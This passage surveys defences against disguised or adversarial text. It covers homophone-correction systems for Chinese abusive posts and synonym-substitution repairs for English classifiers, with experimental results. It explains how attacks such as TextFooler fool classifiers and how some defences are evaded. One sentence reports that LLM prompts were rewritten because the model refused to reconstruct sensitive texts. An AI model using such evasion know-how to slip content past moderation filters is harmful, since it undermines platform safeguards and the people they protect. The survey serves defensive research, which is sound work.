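Simple-CSC is designed to give unrelated characters a much lower probability (a logarithm of −15) than their share in the last row implies, and to allow at most one per token.

These penalties multiply. To change 蕉绿 ("banana-green") to 焦虑 ("anxiety"), the language model has to give 焦虑 about 42 × 42, or 1,750, times the probability of 蕉绿. It should do so in most sentences about worry, but popular puns also appear in language models' training text. *Breaking the Cloak!* gives the example of 辣鸡 ("spicy chicken"), which social media users write for 垃圾 ("rubbish") more often than they write 垃圾. A model trained on their posts may give the disguised spelling the higher probability.

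### The pull of the commoner word

Language models assign higher probabilities to common words, so they tend to over-correct rare ones. In Zhou and colleagues' example, after 小明想去 ("Xiaoming wants to go to"), the model gave a probability of 0.0039 to 苏州, a famous city in Jiangsu, and 0.000003 to 宿州, a less famous city in Anhui with the same toneless pinyin (Suzhou). The penalty for changing one character reduces this ratio from 1,300 to 1 to about 31 to 1, so the system would still change a correct 宿州 to 苏州.

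Zhou and colleagues therefore added a "faithfulness reward", which multiplies the log penalty by 1 + H, where H is the model's uncertainty about the next token on a scale from 0 to 1. When many continuations are plausible, the context is weak evidence, so the system should stay closer to the written text. If H were 0.5, the penalty would rise from 42 to about 270, and 苏州 would still lead by about 5 to 1. On these figures, H would have to exceed 0.92 for the reward to keep 宿州 at this step.

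The penalty is also too small to begin with. Simple-CSC gives every character with the same pinyin a probability of 0.023, although that is the combined share of all such errors. The IBM researchers' model for English divided the probability of an error among the possible errors. If 20 characters shared the 0.023, the lead of 苏州 would fall to about 1.6 to 1 even without the reward.

A second adjustment, the "length reward", adds 2.5 to a token's score for each character after the first. Some tokens in language models' vocabularies cover several characters, such as 施工单位 ("construction unit"). Without the reward, when a writer had typed 师公 ("master") for 施工 ("construction"), Simple-CSC's search filled up with single-character tokens and dropped the right answer early.

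On sentences by learners of Chinese, the length reward raised F1 from 18.0% to 57.4%, and adding the faithfulness reward brought it to just under 60%. A correction counted as successful only if it fixed every error in the sentence and changed nothing else. The share of correct sentences that the system wrongly changed fell from 52.9% to 14.5% with the length reward and to 8.1% with both. On sentences from novels, the faithfulness reward raised precision for individual characters from 39.0% to 55.5% but lowered recall from 46.9% to 41.9%.

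### Similarity as a filter or as a score

A system could also use sound and shape only to decide which characters enter the pool, then let the language model choose freely among them. Zhou and colleagues tried this on the learners' sentences. F1 fell from 59.8% to 6.7%, and the system changed 90.0% of the sentences that were already correct. Most characters resemble many others, and one of those is often more common than the character the writer used.

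Treating every similar character alike, whether it had the same pinyin, similar pinyin or a similar shape, lowered F1 by 7.7 points. Using a published confusion set to identify similar characters instead lowered it by 12.3 points. But F1 changed by less than one point when the researchers replaced their estimated probabilities with the true error rates of each of three test sets. A defender may therefore need only a rough estimate of an attacker's habits, at least while those habits resemble ordinary errors.

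Simple-CSC also often fails even with a good pool. In the learners' writing, 98.7% of the faulty sentences contained only errors involving similar characters, but the system fully corrected only 54.7%. In the novels, the figures were 89.1% and 36.9%. Because pool coverage was high in both, most failures came from finding the errors and choosing the replacements, which Simple-CSC does in one step.

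Simple-CSC did much better on official documents, where the language is more predictable. It had an F1 of 92.0% and wrongly changed only 0.4% of correct sentences, while GPT-4 with ten examples in its prompt had an F1 of 73.2%. However, Simple-CSC is slow. With a 13-billion-parameter model, it took about 1.5 seconds per sentence, roughly 100 times as long as a smaller trained corrector.

Very short texts give the language model little context. The phrase 未挨前兆 means something like "without being near any prior warnings", but the writer meant 胃癌前兆, "early symptoms of stomach cancer". When Zhou and colleagues put "A patient asks:" before such phrases, the model found the right correction. On a collection of medical questions, this prefix raised F1 from 66.0% to 71.1%. A defence could add a similar prefix whenever the source of a text is known, such as a page of restaurant reviews.

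### C²TU: searching for known words

C²TU, the system in *Breaking the Cloak!*, addresses a narrower problem. Instead of correcting every error, it looks for disguised forms of words on a fixed list. Its developers designed it for abusive posts, but the method would work for any list. It has four steps:

1. Build a homophone graph that links characters with the same pinyin in any tone, along with pairs that regional accents confuse, such as n and l or -n and -ng. Each character also has a link to itself.
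2. Compile a lexicon of the words to look for, in their original spelling. The developers removed common disguises such as 辣鸡, because the program should turn these back into ordinary words and not the reverse.
3. Compare every stretch of the text with every listed word of the same length. The two match if the graph links each character in the text to the character in the same position in the word.
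4. Test each match with a language model, and replace the text only if the listed word is likelier in that context.

The third step finds nearly every disguise that the graph and lexicon cover, but it also produces false matches. For example, 干净 (gan1 jing4, "clean") matches 杠精 (gang4 jing1, slang for someone who argues for the sake of it). The tones differ, but the graph ignores tones and links *gan* to *gang* because some speakers confuse the two endings.

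The fourth step should reject this match in 房间很干净 ("the room is very clean"), where 杠精 makes no sense. It should choose 杠精 in 他真是个干净 ("he really is a clean"), because that sentence needs a noun.

### Comparing words by comparing sentences

To run this test, C²TU needs the probability of a word given the text on both sides. Most large language models don't provide this directly because they predict each token only from the text before it, so C²TU compares whole sentences instead.

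Let w be the word in the text, l the listed word, A the text before them and B the text after. The original sentence X is then A, w, B, and the altered sentence X′ is A, l, B. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(w | A, B) = P(A, w, B) / P(A, B) = P(X) / P(A, B)

P(l | A, B) = P(A, l, B) / P(A, B) = P(X′) / P(A, B)

P(A, B) is the total probability of all sentences that begin with A, end with B and have the same number of characters in between. Calculating it would mean trying every possible filling. For a two-character word, 3,500 common characters already give more than 12 million. But both lines contain the same term, so it cancels when one is divided by the other:

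P(w | A, B) / P(l | A, B) = P(X) / P(X′)

The language model can calculate P(X) and P(X′) by multiplying its predictions from left to right. C²TU considers a replacement when P(X′) is greater than P(X).

Splitting the sentence probabilities shows how the text after the word enters the comparison:

log P(X′) − log P(X) = [log P(l | A) − log P(w | A)] + [log P(B | A, l) − log P(B | A, w)]

The first bracket measures how well each word follows the text before it, and the second measures how well the rest of the sentence follows each word. The developers tested a version that used only the text before the word, which would have no context at the start of a sentence. It did clearly worse on both of their datasets.

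C²TU also has a faster version that uses BERT. It masks the characters of a word one at a time, with the others visible, and averages their log probabilities. The cancellation above doesn't apply, because these separate predictions don't multiply to the probability of the whole word. They also favour characters that often appear together. For example, 焦 is easy to predict in almost any sentence when 虑 is visible.

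### What the test leaves out

Under the full noisy-channel rule, C²TU would replace w with l only if

P(l | A, B) × P(w | l) > P(w | A, B) × P(w | w)

C²TU's actual test omits the factors P(w | l) and P(w | w). This assumes that a writer who means l is as likely to write w as a writer who means w. The homophone graph serves as a crude channel model that either allows a substitution or rules it out. Simple-CSC would require an advantage of about 1,750 to 1 before changing two characters to others with the same pinyin, while C²TU accepts any advantage above 1 to 1.

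Simple-CSC performed very badly when the language model could choose freely among similar characters. That freedom causes much less trouble here because the lexicon rules out most replacements. For example, a more common word can't replace 宿州 unless it is in the lexicon. Still, a threshold above zero would make sense where disguises are rare, especially for lexicon words with common homophones.

### Why the strongest replacement comes first

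A text may contain several disguised words, each of which distorts the context for the others. C²TU therefore makes one replacement at a time. It applies the match with the largest gain in log probability, then rescores the remaining matches in the new sentence. It stops when no remaining replacement would make the sentence more likely.

Take 我鸭梨很大,特别蕉绿 (literally "my pear is very big, especially banana-green"), a disguised form of "I'm under a lot of pressure and especially anxious". Suppose the lexicon contained both original words and the language model gave these gains, which are invented for illustration:

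| Replacement | Gain at first | Gain after the first replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 鸭梨 ("pear") → 压力 ("pressure") | +6.0 | – |
| 蕉绿 ("banana-green") → 焦虑 ("anxiety") | −0.5 | +4.0 |

At first, 鸭梨 (pear) makes 蕉绿 (banana green) seem plausible, so a system that tested each match only once would restore 压力 (pressure) and leave 蕉绿 in place. C²TU restores 压力 first and then rescores the remaining matches. In a sentence about pressure, 焦虑 (anxiety) is much more likely than 蕉绿. Rescoring can also protect correct words, since a replacement that seemed plausible in a garbled sentence may no longer seem plausible once the words around it make sense.

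A version of C²TU that made all the favourable replacements in a single round did worse on both datasets, with both BERT and a large language model. Repeated scoring takes more computation, since ten matches could require scoring up to 55 altered sentences (10 in the first round, 9 in the second, and so on). C²TU was still faster than Simple-CSC, because scoring a finished sentence takes less work than generating one. But it never reverses a replacement, so an early mistake becomes part of the context for every later decision.

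### ToxiCloakCN

Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) created one of the two datasets in *ToxiCloakCN*. They selected 4,582 sentences (2,293 offensive and 2,289 not) from an existing collection of Chinese social media posts. They then used a program to replace words with homophones from a dictionary, with a target of changing 30% of the characters in each sentence. Higher rates made the sentences hard to understand, and lower rates caused too little disruption.

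Xiao and colleagues built the dataset to test classifiers. A filter that looked for listed words detected almost nothing after the substitutions. With instructions in Chinese, GPT-4o's F1 for telling offensive from inoffensive sentences fell from 79.6% on unaltered sentences to 72.7% on disguised ones. Adding the pinyin of each sentence raised the score on disguised sentences to 74.1% but lowered the score on unaltered ones to 76.3%. For three smaller models, the pinyin lowered the score on disguised sentences or left it unchanged.

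GPT-4o sometimes labeled a sentence correctly without understanding the disguise. For example, it correctly judged one sentence to be offensive but couldn't explain the disguised phrase, which a human annotator reconstructed. C²TU's developers used the same dataset for the harder task of recovering the original words.

### Results with and without the language model

This table gives C²TU's percentage scores for restoring individual characters. The second dataset, COLDataset, is another collection of Chinese posts. "Matching alone" means replacing every match without a test.

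| Method | ToxiCloakCN recall | ToxiCloakCN precision | COLDataset recall | COLDataset precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching alone | 77.83 | 9.74 | 89.11 | 85.77 |
| Tested with BERT | 54.50 | 83.04 | 85.51 | 99.50 |
| Tested with a large language model | 64.13 | 90.41 | 87.66 | 99.70 |

About 26 in every 1,000 characters of ToxiCloakCN were altered. Matching alone restored 20 of these but wrongly changed 187 unaltered characters. With the large language model, C²TU restored 17 and wrongly changed 2, which is a better result for most purposes.

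The language model also helped choose between listed words that matched the same text. Matching alone flagged 92.74% of the altered characters but restored only 77.83%, so it put the wrong character in about 15% of the altered positions. With the large language model, C²TU put the wrong character in only 5% and left about 31% unchanged.

The scores for whole sentences are stricter, since a restoration counts only if it recovers every disguised character and leaves the others alone. These are the F1 scores, in per cent:

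| System | ToxiCloakCN | COLDataset |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, following instructions | 20.21 | 31.99 |
| Simple-CSC with Baichuan2-13B | 41.28 | 57.36 |
| C²TU with Qwen2.5-7B | 63.52 | 86.30 |
| C²TU with LLaMA3-8B | 64.30 | 86.25 |
| C²TU with Baichuan2-7B | 70.01 | 88.54 |

C²TU did best with every language model tried, although its models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared with 13 billion for Simple-CSC's and 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3. Human judges also preferred its results to those of Simple-CSC. The abstract of *Breaking the Cloak!* reports an improvement in F1 of up to 71% over the best competitor, which is a relative figure. On ToxiCloakCN, F1 for individual characters was 75.04% with C²TU and 43.77% with Simple-CSC, a difference of 31 percentage points.

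But the comparison favours C²TU, which had a list of the words to look for. Neither Simple-CSC nor DeepSeek-V3 had the list, and DeepSeek-V3 was told to correct disguised characters and keep the sentence the same length. Part of C²TU's advantage must therefore come from the list. DeepSeek-V3 also dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to current models.

The lexicon also suited the test unusually well. Xiao and colleagues chose their offensive sentences because they contained words from an existing list, and C²TU's lexicon for ToxiCloakCN is a cleaned version of that list. The pool therefore contained nearly all the words C²TU had to find.

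Xiao and colleagues aimed to replace 30% of the characters, but only 2.6% count as altered in C²TU's results. The most likely explanation is that the test covers only disguised forms of listed words. If so, a recall of 64.13% means that C²TU restored nearly two thirds of the characters in that group, not of all the characters the program had changed.

Precision would also be lower in text with fewer altered characters. If they were a tenth as common and C²TU made the same number of false replacements, its precision would fall from 90% to about 48%.

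### Why matching alone worked on COLDataset

Without a language model, matching had a precision of 85.77% on COLDataset and only 9.74% on ToxiCloakCN, mainly because of the length of the listed words.

The lexicon for ToxiCloakCN has 387 entries, including about two dozen single characters. One of these is 鸡 (ji1, "chicken"). Because the graph ignores tones, 鸡 matches 机 ("machine"), 记 ("remember"), 几 ("several") and every other character pronounced *ji*, so ordinary sentences contain many such matches.

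The 115 entries for COLDataset are the search terms researchers used to collect the posts, such as 北京 ("Beijing") and 爸爸 ("dad"). Each has at least two characters, so a false match requires at least two consecutive characters to sound like the entry by chance. If one character in 100 sounded like a given character, and neighbouring characters were independent, only about one pair in 10,000 would match a given two-character word.

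Altered characters also made up more of the text in COLDataset (6.3%) than in ToxiCloakCN (2.6%), which raises precision even if the number of false replacements stays the same. But this explains only a small part of the gap, because if matching had made as many false replacements on COLDataset as on ToxiCloakCN, its precision there would have been about 23%.

A defence could therefore treat long and short words differently, although C²TU uses the same test for both. Such a defence might replace a four-character match on fairly weak evidence from the context but require a large advantage before replacing a single character.

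### Known words of equal length

C²TU can restore only words on its list. A new insult, a name or an ordinary word that is not on the list stays disguised, so somebody has to keep the list up to date. Simple-CSC can produce any sentence its language model can, but it is much more likely than C²TU to change words that were never disguised.

Both systems keep the number of characters the same, so neither can turn 禾斗 back into 科, or "kebi" into 科比. For C²TU, the restriction comes from the matching step, which compares characters position by position. The probability test also relies on equal lengths. If w and l had different lengths, P(A, B) would cover a different set of sentences for each, and the terms would no longer cancel. Longer sentences also tend to have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so a direct comparison would favour the shorter word.

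C²TU's developers say it doesn't handle split characters, emoji or puns between languages. Real users mix these freely with homophones. Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 offensive posts from the Chinese platform RedNote in which people had disguised words by sound. Their paper, *Lost in Pronunciation*, criticizes most earlier tests for relying on rule-based substitutions, which lack the inventiveness of real users. This criticism applies to ToxiCloakCN, whose homophones came from a dictionary. Its developers, Xiao and colleagues, recommend collecting disguised text from real forums.

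## Replacements that restore the classifier's answer but not the original word

C²TU and Simple-CSC succeed only when they restore the writer's original characters. Many defences for English classifiers aim only to make the classifier give the correct label again. They do this by replacing words, often far more than the attacker did.

### Why more substitutions can undo an attack

An attack program tries many synonyms, keeps the ones that most reduce the classifier's score for the correct label, and usually stops as soon as the label changes. The resulting text lies just past the boundary between two labels, and only a few words with unusually strong effects keep it there. If a defence replaces one of them with another synonym, the new word will probably reduce the score less.

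Suppose a classifier adds up a score for each word and labels a review positive when the total, z, is above 0. A favourable review has a z of 2.0. An attacker replaces three words worth +0.5 each with their lowest-scoring synonyms, worth −0.3 each, so z falls by 2.4 to −0.4. If the average synonym of these words is worth +0.3, replacing one of the three with a random synonym raises z by 0.6 on average, to +0.2, and the positive label returns. Replacing three of the +0.5 words in the unaltered review with random synonyms lowers z only to 1.4 on average.

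In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) took 1,000 news texts attacked with TextFooler and replaced 40% of the words with a token for an unknown word, which can't restore the original words. The classifier still recovered the correct label for half of the attacked texts, and its accuracy on unaltered texts stayed above 90%. Random synonyms worked better than the unknown-word token because they preserved more of the content.

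### SEM: one word for each group of synonyms

Two of the same researchers had earlier tried to remove the attacker's choice of synonym altogether. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, describe a method called SEM, which does for meaning what GUIDE does for sound. It gives all the words in a group of synonyms the same code, and the code is itself a word. The pool for each word is its ten nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, leaving out any at a distance of 0.5 or more. SEM builds its table of codes once:

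1. Go through the dictionary from the most frequent word to the rarest, skipping words that already have a code.
2. If any of the word's neighbours has a code, copy the code of the nearest one. Otherwise the word becomes its own code.
3. Give the same code to every neighbour that still lacks one.

The classifier receives only encoded text, both in training and in use. If "wonderful" is the code for "wondrous", the classifier gives the same answer whichever word an attacker writes.

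The earlier example of five words on a line shows how groups form. "Wonderful" was at 0, "wondrous" at 3, "miraculous" at 4, "magical" at 4.5 and "enchanted" at 5. Suppose that "wonderful" is the most frequent word, "magical" is the next, and words up to 3 apart are neighbours. "Wonderful" gets its own code, and its neighbour "wondrous" gets the same one. "Magical" is too far from "wonderful" to be its neighbour, but it gets the code from "wondrous", and "miraculous" and "enchanted" then get it from "magical". All five words become "wonderful", although "enchanted" is 5 away from it. With a limit of 2, "wonderful" stays alone and the other four become "magical", so swapping "wonderful" for "wondrous" would still change the classifier's input.

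These are BERT's accuracies, in per cent, under the PWWS attack with SEM as the defense. Yahoo! Answers is a collection of questions and answers on ten topics.

| Collection | Unaltered, no defence | Unaltered, SEM | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 92.3 | 89.5 | 40.7 | 89.3 |
| AG News | 94.6 | 94.1 | 68.0 | 88.5 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 77.7 | 76.2 | 34.3 | 66.8 |

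The near-perfect protection on IMDb may be partly due to how the defense was tested. Wang and colleagues say they built the synonym sets for all methods from the same embeddings. If "all methods" includes the attacks, many of the attacker's swaps would have been between words in the same group and changed nothing.

An obvious objection to SEM is that it erases distinctions between words. The researchers responded by replacing 10% of the words in news texts with arbitrary ones, which lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy by only 2.4%. This shows that a topic classifier depends little on any one word, but not that a reader could do without the distinctions.

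### RS&V: random synonyms and a vote

SEM requires a newly trained classifier. Randomized substitution and vote (RS&V), from the 2021 paper, works with an existing one. Its pool for each word combines WordNet synonyms with up to six embedding neighbours. RS&V makes 25 copies of the text and replaces a random 60% of the words in each (80% for the long IMDb reviews), leaving very common words such as "the" alone. It then adds up the classifier's raw scores:

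voted label = the class y with the highest Σᵢ f_y(xᵢ)

Here f_y(xᵢ) is the score for class y on copy i. If the voted label differs from the classifier's label for the received text, RS&V flags the text as attacked and returns the voted label.

Voting helps because a new word in any one random copy may cause a wrong label. If each copy independently had a 70% chance of getting the correct label, a simple majority of 25 would be right about 98% of the time. The gain is smaller because real copies share many words. If most copies of a text get the wrong label, voting makes that error more certain. In tests, accuracy levelled off at about ten copies.

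These are the percentages for BERT and the TextFooler attack:

| Collection | Unaltered, no defence | Unaltered, RS&V | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, RS&V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.9 | 94.6 | 61.3 | 92.5 |
| IMDb | 91.9 | 92.1 | 9.5 | 89.1 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 76.7 | 75.8 | 17.9 | 71.6 |

In a report about a security flaw in web browsers, TextFooler replaced "features" with "hallmarks" and "flaw" with "weakness", among other changes, and the classifier's label changed from science and technology to world news. In one of RS&V's copies, "features" and "flaw" returned by chance, but "puts users at risk", which the attack had not changed, became "blue users at risk". In another copy, "Tabbed browsing, one of the more popular features" had become "Tabbed look, one of the more popular hallmarks". The vote still gave "science and technology" with 93.6% confidence. Wang and colleagues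 note that DISP and FGWS also recovered this report's label without recovering its text.

The attacks in the table had no access to RS&V. In a harder test on AG News, with an older type of classifier, the attacker could query the classifier and the defence together. Accuracy under PWWS then fell from 85.1% to 81.4% with RS&V, and from 75.8% to 45.4% with FGWS, which an attacker can evade by choosing common words. The researchers suggest that RS&V's random choices make it hard for an attack program to find out which changes help.

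### Repair through perturbation: two classifiers and a stopping rule

RS&V always makes the same number of copies. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* describes a system that keeps making them until the evidence for one label is strong enough. It uses two classifiers of different designs, since an attack on one often affects the other less. If they give class i the probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, their disagreement is

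D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The system flags a text if the two labels differ or if D exceeds a threshold. In one example, an attack turned "an appealingly juvenile trifle" into "a delightful childish trifle" and rephrased the rest of the sentence. Both classifiers wrongly labeled the result negative, one with 97% confidence and the other with 68%. D was 0.26, above the threshold of 0.11, so the system flagged the text anyway.

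The system then generates altered copies in one of three ways. It can replace up to four random words with neighbours from an embedding space, or replace the words that contribute most to the disagreement. It can also use back-translation, as TextShelter does. The system discards any copy that still triggers the detector.

The stopping rule weighs two hypotheses about a label, that 96% of such copies would receive it or that only 64% would. If z of the k copies so far have received the label, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

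(0.64 / 0.96)^z × (0.36 / 0.04)^(k − z) = (2/3)^z × 9^(k − z)

The system accepts the label when this ratio falls to 1/9 or below, and rejects it at 9 or above. Six copies in a row with the same label are enough for acceptance. A single copy with a different label multiplies the ratio by 9, and the system then needs eleven copies in favour instead of six.

The tests covered news in four categories, short film reviews and IMDb reviews. The target classifiers had mislabelled every attacked text, so accuracy before repair was zero. Averaged over three attacks, random synonyms restored the correct label for 52.6% of the texts, targeted synonyms for 54.4% and back-translation for 77.2%. The abstract's figure of about 80% matches an average that excludes the TextFooler attack. Targeted synonyms took about a second per text and random ones about a minute.

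The method assumes that most copies get the correct label. The paper reports that this held in every case, but its table contradicts this for TextFooler attacks on the news texts, where only 38% to 40% of the copies with random synonyms were labelled correctly.

A repair can restore the correct label without restoring the original wording. One original review described "a silly, self-indulgent film", and the attack changed this to "a silly, indulgent film". The version repaired with targeted synonyms reads "a silly, sumptuous movies". The classifier correctly labelled it negative, although "sumptuous" is closer to praise than the attacker's word.

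### Mask-and-refill purification

A thesaurus or a list of neighbours limits what a defence can insert. Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, use BERT's whole vocabulary instead. (This is a different Li from the one behind AdvGraph.) Their system makes 16 copies of the text, masks random words in each, and inserts extra masks between words. BERT fills all the masks from context. The classifier then labels every copy, and the system averages the probabilities:

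S = (1/16) Σᵢ softmax(F(X̂ᵢ))

X̂ᵢ is a refilled copy, F gives the classifier's raw scores, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The system masks words at random, so it doesn't need to find the altered ones. It fills the masks with whatever BERT predicts, whether or not that is the original word.

In the full version, a single BERT model both fills in words and classifies the text, and it is trained with small perturbations to the embeddings. The table shows its accuracy (%) under TextFooler when the attacker could choose among 12 or 50 candidates for each word.

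| Collection | Defence | Unaltered | 12 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | None | 94.1 | 20.4 | 2.8 |
| IMDb | Mask and refill | 93.0 | 81.5 | 51.0 |
| AG News | None | 92.0 | 32.8 | 19.4 |
| AG News | Mask and refill | 90.6 | 61.5 | 34.9 |

These figures look worse than RS&V's, but here the attack program searched for words that would fool the defended system, whereas RS&V's main results come from texts prepared to fool the classifier alone.

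On a sample of 100 IMDb reviews, refilling without the special training raised accuracy from 10% to 72%, and the training added another 14 points. The untrained version reached only 20% when it used a single refilled copy instead of several, so most of the protection came from averaging.

A refilled text can get the correct label without recovering the original words. One reviewer had written "I keep running out of space on powerboards", meaning extension sockets. After an attack and a refill, one copy read "kept working out of spaces on power skateboards", and another had "bed" instead of "spaces". The classifier labeled both correctly as positive, with about 80% confidence.

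### RAPID: attacking the false label

Random changes waste effort on words that don't affect the label. Yang and Li (2024), in *The Best Defense is Attack*, direct the changes with an attack program. Their system, RAPID, trains one model both to classify texts and to detect attacked ones, using examples from PWWS, TextFooler and BAE. Texts that pass the detector keep their label. For the others, RAPID takes three steps:

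1. It assumes that the current label is false and runs PWWS against it, replacing words with synonyms until the label changes.
2. It produces three such versions and compares the model's internal representations of them.
3. It returns the label of the version most similar to the others.

In the paper's example, an attack changes "the most intriguing exploration of alienation" to "the most intriguing investigation of alienation". RAPID recovers the label with "the most interesting investigation of alienation". It keeps the attacker's word "investigation" and replaces the original word "intriguing", so the repaired sentence has two wrong words instead of one.

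The table gives results for BERT and TextFooler, in per cent. Amazon is a collection of product reviews.

| Collection | Number of classes | Unaltered | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, RAPID | Repair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 91.7 | 16.2 | 89.7 | 99.86 |
| Amazon | 2 | 94.2 | 21.8 | 94.0 | 99.99 |
| AG News | 4 | 94.3 | 50.5 | 92.1 | 96.76 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 10 | 76.5 | 13.6 | 70.5 | 93.54 |

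In the same tests, RS&V reached 82.5% on AG News but only 39.7% on SST-2, whose short sentences contain few other words to outweigh a bad substitute.

### What the 99.9% measures

Yang and Li report a repair accuracy of up to 99.9%, the figure in the last column. They describe it as the share of detected attacked texts that get the correct label back, though the formula in their appendix doesn't explicitly exclude undetected ones. Repair accuracy doesn't measure how many words RAPID restored.

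Repair accuracy measured only on detected texts leaves out the attacks that the detector missed. On SST-2, RAPID detected 79.0% of the successful BAE attacks and had a repair accuracy of 99.3%. If that accuracy covers only detected texts, RAPID detected and repaired about 78% of these attacks. On AG News, it detected only 57.6% of successful BAE attacks.

With two classes, restoring the correct label is also nearly trivial once the detector is right. A successful attack produces the wrong label, so the other label must be correct. A program that reversed the label of every detected text would score 100% without changing a word. RAPID's 99.99% on Amazon therefore mostly reflects how reliably PWWS changed the label. The 92% to 96% on Yahoo! Answers is more informative because that dataset has ten classes.

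*Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* uses the same shortcut. If both classifiers give a flagged text the same label, the algorithm rules that label out from the start. In a two-class task, this leaves only the other label, so a correctly labelled text flagged by mistake cannot be given the right label.

Yang and Li say that RAPID repairs the "semantics" of attacked texts, by which they mean the features that the model computes. Because the model was trained to separate the labels, a text that regains its label will tend to have features similar to the original's. When the researchers had ChatGPT-3.5 judge the wording, it rated 68% to 82% of RAPID's repaired texts unnatural, depending on the dataset and attack, compared with 78% to 99% for RS&V. They responded that "the aim of adversarial defense is to repair model outputs".

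### Newer defences

These five systems date from 2019 to 2024, and their tests used classifiers that are now old. Research in 2025 and 2026 has taken several directions, and one paper measures both label recovery and word recovery on the same system.

Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, built a dictionary of substitutions that often change the label of a film review, such as "brilliant" to "brainy". Their defence corrects spelling, then looks for the substitutes and reverses them. If several reversals are possible, it makes several versions and takes the majority label among those versions and the received text. In a tie, it chooses the opposite of the received text's label. Reversing an ordinary word by mistake seldom does harm, because few of the dictionary's substitutions also change the label in the other direction.

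With BERT on IMDb, the defence by Enhos and colleagues gave the classifier an F1 between 88.4% and 97.4% across four attacks. But it reversed only 22.1% of the altered words, and 78.7% of those reversals gave the exact original, so it restored about 17% of the altered words. FGWS reversed 68.9%, and 42.0% of those reversals were exact, so it restored about 29%. The new defence's individual reversals were more accurate, which partly supports its presentation as a step forward in recovering the input. But FGWS restored more words in total, even though its F1 was lower under all four attacks.

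*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a large language model for mask-and-refill, instructing it to replace each mask with the most likely word. Early versions of the instructions had to be changed because the model often refused to reconstruct sensitive texts. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), mask-and-refill was also the forerunner of DiffuseDef, which adds noise to the classifier's internal representation of a text, removes the noise in several steps, and averages the results, without producing a repaired text.

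Certified defences drop the repair too. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) both aim for a classifier that keeps its label under every combination of synonyms:

f(x′) = f(x) = y for every x′ in S(x)

S(x) contains every text that synonym swaps can make from x. If each word of a 20-word sentence has ten synonyms, S(x) contains 11²⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁰, texts. That is too many to test one by one, so the guarantee has to come from a mathematical bound. The guarantee covers only the synonyms in the chosen sets.

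### When the label is enough

A replacement can restore the classifier's label without restoring the original word. Suppose a classifier sorts comments about landlords into favourable and unfavourable. Its score starts at −0.2 and changes by +1.2 for "promptly", −0.1 for "hastily", +0.3 for "returned", −0.5 for "deposit" (a common word in complaints) and +0.2 for "rent".

| Stage | Text | z | Probability of "favourable" |
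|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The landlord promptly returned our deposit | +0.8 | 0.69 |
| After the attack | The landlord hastily returned our deposit | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| After the defence | The landlord hastily returned our rent | +0.2 | 0.55 |

The defence counts as a full success because the classifier gives the correct label again. But the attacker's word is still in the comment, which now describes a different event. Landlords normally return a deposit when a tenant leaves, while returning rent suggests that something was wrong with the home.

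A spam filter needs only a label to decide where a message goes, so it doesn't matter whether the original words are restored. The filter can discard the scrambled copies and deliver the message as it arrived. Label recovery also avoids the main limit on restoration, since the original word doesn't have to be in the pool. It doesn't penalise harmless differences either, such as "film" for "movie", which a test of exact wording would count as errors.

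Restoring the classifier's answer without the original word is harder to defend when the system outputs something other than a label. A translation or summarisation program given the last line of the table would repeat its false account of the money. Yang and Li themselves warn that RAPID's new substitutions may be unsafe for machine translation. Giving these programs the text as received avoids the defence's errors but keeps the attacker's, so they need the original words.

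A human reviewer may be better off with the attacked text than with such a repair. "Hastily returned our deposit" is slightly awkward, but the facts are right. The reviewer also needs to know which words are doubtful, and a vote over 25 scrambled copies doesn't identify them. *ExplainableGuard* (2025), in which a language model explains each change it makes, at least gives the reviewer explanations to check. Without them, a moderator who quotes the repaired version in a decision may quote words that nobody wrote.

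## Rewriting the whole sentence without a fixed pool

A defence can also escape the limits of a candidate pool by having a model write out the whole corrected sentence. Given the received text x, the model produces an output y one token at a time, choosing each token on the basis of x and what it has written so far:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Without a fixed pool, the candidates are all the sentences the model can write. The output can be longer or shorter than the input, so the model can delete an inserted symbol, supply a missing letter or rejoin a split character. Neither C²TU nor Simple-CSC can do any of these.

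Without a fixed pool, coverage rises to practically 100%, but choosing the right sentence becomes harder. Even with only 3,500 common characters, there are about 10⁷¹ possible sentences of 20 characters. The model can also change any part of the text. A system with a pool leaves unflagged words alone, while a generative model has to copy them. If it copies each character correctly 99% of the time, it reproduces a 40-character comment without a mistake only 67% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy per character, this rises to 96%.

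### Correction as translation

Li, Du and colleagues (2020), in *TextShield*, treated disguised Chinese as a foreign language to translate into ordinary Chinese. (They went on to develop AdvGraph, and their system shares only its name with the TextShield of 2023.) One network reads the altered sentence and another writes the original. Training minimises the average of

−log P(original | altered)

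over 2 million pairs of sentences for each task. A program made the pairs by altering film comments and social media posts in six ways. It inserted characters, wrote words in pinyin, split characters, switched to traditional forms, and substituted look-alikes and homophones. After translation, the text goes to a classifier that also uses the sound and shape of each character.

The researchers measured the results by word error rate, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn a text into the original, divided by the original's length. On artificially altered abusive posts, translation reduced the rate from 19.8% to 5.1%. They also collected 2,000 abusive posts that real users had disguised and restored the originals by hand. On these, translation reduced the rate from 29.2% to 12.2%, while a commercial spelling corrector from Baidu left it at 29.1%. Translation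 cut the rate by 74% on the artificially altered posts but by only 58% on the real ones, and by 42% on a second collection of real posts.

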